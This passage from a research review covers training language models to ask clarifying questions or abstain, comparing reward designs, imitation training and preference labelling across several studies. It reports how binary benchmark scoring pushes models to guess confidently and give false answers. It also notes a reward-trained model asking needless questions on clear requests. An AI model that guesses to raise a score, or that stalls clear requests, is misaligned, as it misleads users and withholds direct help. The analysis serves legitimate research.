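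This setting is very favorable for imitation. The demonstrations came from a nearly optimal questioner, which few real tasks have, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the outcome. Deciding whether to ask was also easy, because an unambiguous request came with a list of only one object. The model learned to make that decision from just 150 demonstration dialogues, but it then named the right object in only 33% of the dialogues that needed several questions, compared with 88% after full training. Khebour and Krishnaswamy kept the penalty for asking a question at 0.1 throughout, so they didn't test a change in that penalty, which is where rewards should help most.

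### Rewarding questions about what is missing

Even if nobody can write the ideal question for each situation, a developer can list what a good question should find out. *When and What to Ask* introduces AskBench, which removes important details from ordinary exam questions and keeps a list of them. A medical question might lose the patient's age and history of diabetes. A second language model plays the user, reveals a detail only if asked for it, and judges the final answer.

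The same list provides the training reward. Before the last turn, the model gets the following for each message:

| Message | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives a final answer too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |

On the last turn, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and −2 for asking another question. The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B with this reward and another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example dialogues in which the assistant asks for the missing details.

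| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct answers, details missing | Obtained every detail before answering | Asked needless questions | Health conversations (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 0.526 |
| SFT | 42.5% | 57.9% | 11.1% | 0.247 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 0.606 |

Both methods taught the model to ask, but SFT more than halved the model's score on a separate test of health conversations. Part of the gain in correct answers may have little to do with asking, because accuracy on medical exam questions with nothing missing also rose after reinforcement learning, from 65.3% to 93.6%. The share of cases in which the model obtained every detail is better evidence that it learned to ask.

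The reinforcement-trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On another set of tasks, it asked for clarification on 94.1% of vague requests, up from 64.7%, but the share of clear requests it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. Judging from the percentages, there may have been only 8 clear requests, in which case the drop amounts to three requests. The model probably asked unnecessarily because every training request had something missing, so it never earned a reward for answering a complete request immediately.

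### Rewarding information, with no example questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, don't need a list of missing details, only the user's true goal. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to assist a separate customer-service agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the small model can put a question to a simulated user or do nothing. Its reward is

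$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

where $G$ is the user's goal, written out in $L$ tokens, $x$ is the record so far, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the user's reply. The reward measures how much more probable the exchange makes the true goal, according to the small model itself. The average reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, which means that each token of the goal became roughly 16% more probable. Not asking earns zero, and a distracting exchange can earn less than zero.

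This training used no demonstrations of good questions. But the model already asked 4.2 questions per task before training, and the reward taught it to ask fewer, reducing the number to 1.3. The result therefore doesn't show that a reward can teach a model an act it lacks.

The agent completed 15.4% of tasks with no help, 14.9% with the untrained assistant and 17.8% with the trained one. Across five different agents, the trained assistant raised success by an average of 3.7 percentage points. These are small differences on 165 test tasks. When Deng and colleagues gave the first agent the user's full intent at the start, it succeeded only 18% of the time, so better questions could hardly have raised its success rate further.

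They also tried leaving out the second logarithm, and success fell to 12.8%. This is puzzling because training compares questions sampled for the same situation, and the second logarithm is the same for all of them, so it should cancel out. The drop may come from a difference in how the two versions scored not asking, or from chance.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models answer prematurely because preference labels usually judge one reply at a time. They label preferences by continuing the conversation instead:

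1. The model proposes several replies to an ambiguous question, some of which may be clarifying questions.
2. For each clarifying question, simulated users with different meanings in mind respond.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. The preferred reply is the one that gets the most users the answer they wanted. In a tie, a direct answer beats a question.

If half the users mean American football and half mean soccer, a direct answer can satisfy only half of them, while asking which sport they mean can satisfy everyone.

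Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 on matching users' intended answers with direct answers and 31.5 after SFT on clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Its score was 30.9 after further training on preferences from an ordinary reward model, which judges single replies, but 36.5 when the preferences were based on the continued conversation. The other two models in the experiment also did best with preferences based on continued conversations.

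Every reply in this comparison was a clarifying question, so it shows that ordinary labels rank questions poorly, but it doesn't test the suspicion that they favor premature answers over questions. UltraFeedback provides more direct evidence, since its rejected responses contained questions more often than its preferred ones. The comparison's simulated users also knew the target answer, so their replies may have contained hints. The score rose from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with only one meaning.

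In a further experiment, the model could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, these choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected from random choices. The model was better at identifying when its own direct answer would be right.

### Acts too rare to reward

Zhang, Knox and Choi began with SFT on example questions, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy with SFT on the ideal questioner. One good reason to start with SFT is that reinforcement learning can strengthen an act only if the model sometimes produces it.

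Suppose a model asks for clarification once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples 16 attempts per prompt. The chance that at least one of them contains a question is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

The other 98.4% of groups contain only guesses, so training can't compare a guess with any other kind of response. If all 16 guesses are wrong, they earn the same reward and GRPO makes no update. Repeating the calculation with the probabilities from the opening section's worked example shows how much the outcome depends on the model's behavior after imitation training.

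| Situation in the worked example, cue present | Chance of asking per attempt | Chance of at least one question in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation training | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 500 ordinary demonstrations, shared bias | 19% | 97% |
| 5,000 ordinary demonstrations, shared bias | 2.4% | 32% |
| 500 demonstrations that ignore the cue | 0.5% | 8% |

GRPO can reinforce an act that appears only once in 1,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per prompt, the act would appear at least once for about 160 of 10,000 prompts. If 15 attempts guess wrong and the other asks and then answers correctly, GRPO scores that attempt almost four standard deviations above the group's average and strongly reinforces it. But a lucky guess earns a reward of 1, slightly more than the 0.9 for asking first, so the advantage of asking shows only over many prompts.

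Preference training can avoid this limit because the better response in a pair can come from a source other than the model being trained, as in When2Call's pairs for tool use. The limit didn't affect the method that trained Qwen3-4B on one unanswerable problem, because that model already abstained on nearly half of such questions.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how the starting model affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. They used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 3.2 3B about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely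 did either.

The team then fine-tuned Llama briefly on worked examples that included these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, so the habits mattered more than correct answers. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30–35%.

Fine-tuning on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which then stopped trying the useful habits during reinforcement learning. This is directly relevant to whether imitation can suppress an act, because the model had the habits, the demonstrations left them out, and later rewards didn't bring them back. However, the demonstrations left out all reasoning, not just checking and backtracking. Backtracking also means giving up on one approach rather than on the task, and every Countdown attempt aims at a solution.

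### Guessing because of the scoring

Even a model that often declines, asks, voices doubt or stops may lose these behaviors in training if the reward gives them no credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is why finished models keep making things up. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests encourage guessing.

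Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 of the 40 right, and scores 68 while giving 32 false answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers this way, with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the test's instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

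$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > t$$

At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so the honest model still scores 60 and the guesser falls to 36. At 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model fitted closely to that text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text contains no errors and includes some people admitting that they don't know. Those admissions don't match what the model knows, just as the randomly placed "I don't know" answers didn't in the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues.

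Tests of finished models can't distinguish the scoring account from the missing-demonstrations account, because both predict that the model will guess. The timing of the change is more informative, since missing demonstrations should reduce abstention during SFT, while scoring should reduce it during later training with rewards. In Tülu 3, abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply after SFT, while reinforcement learning lowered average abstention by only one or two points. But scoring can also be the reason that demonstrations are missing, because developers often use test scores to choose their SFT data, and a filter that keeps only correct results removes honest admissions of failure.

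A cleaner test would compare four versions of one base model. Two would learn from demonstrations that include abstentions where appropriate, and two from similar demonstrations without them. In each pair, one model would then get reinforcement learning with no credit for abstaining, and the other with a penalty for wrong answers. All four would practice on the same mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

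If missing demonstrations are the main cause, the two models that saw abstentions should keep abstaining under either scoring rule. If scoring is the main cause, the two models that got no credit for abstaining should end up guessing, and the other two should learn to abstain, whatever they imitated first. The penalty might instead restore abstention only in the model that saw examples of it. To interpret that result, the researchers would have to measure how often each model abstained before reinforcement learning, because the other model might have abstained too rarely for the reward to strengthen the behavior.
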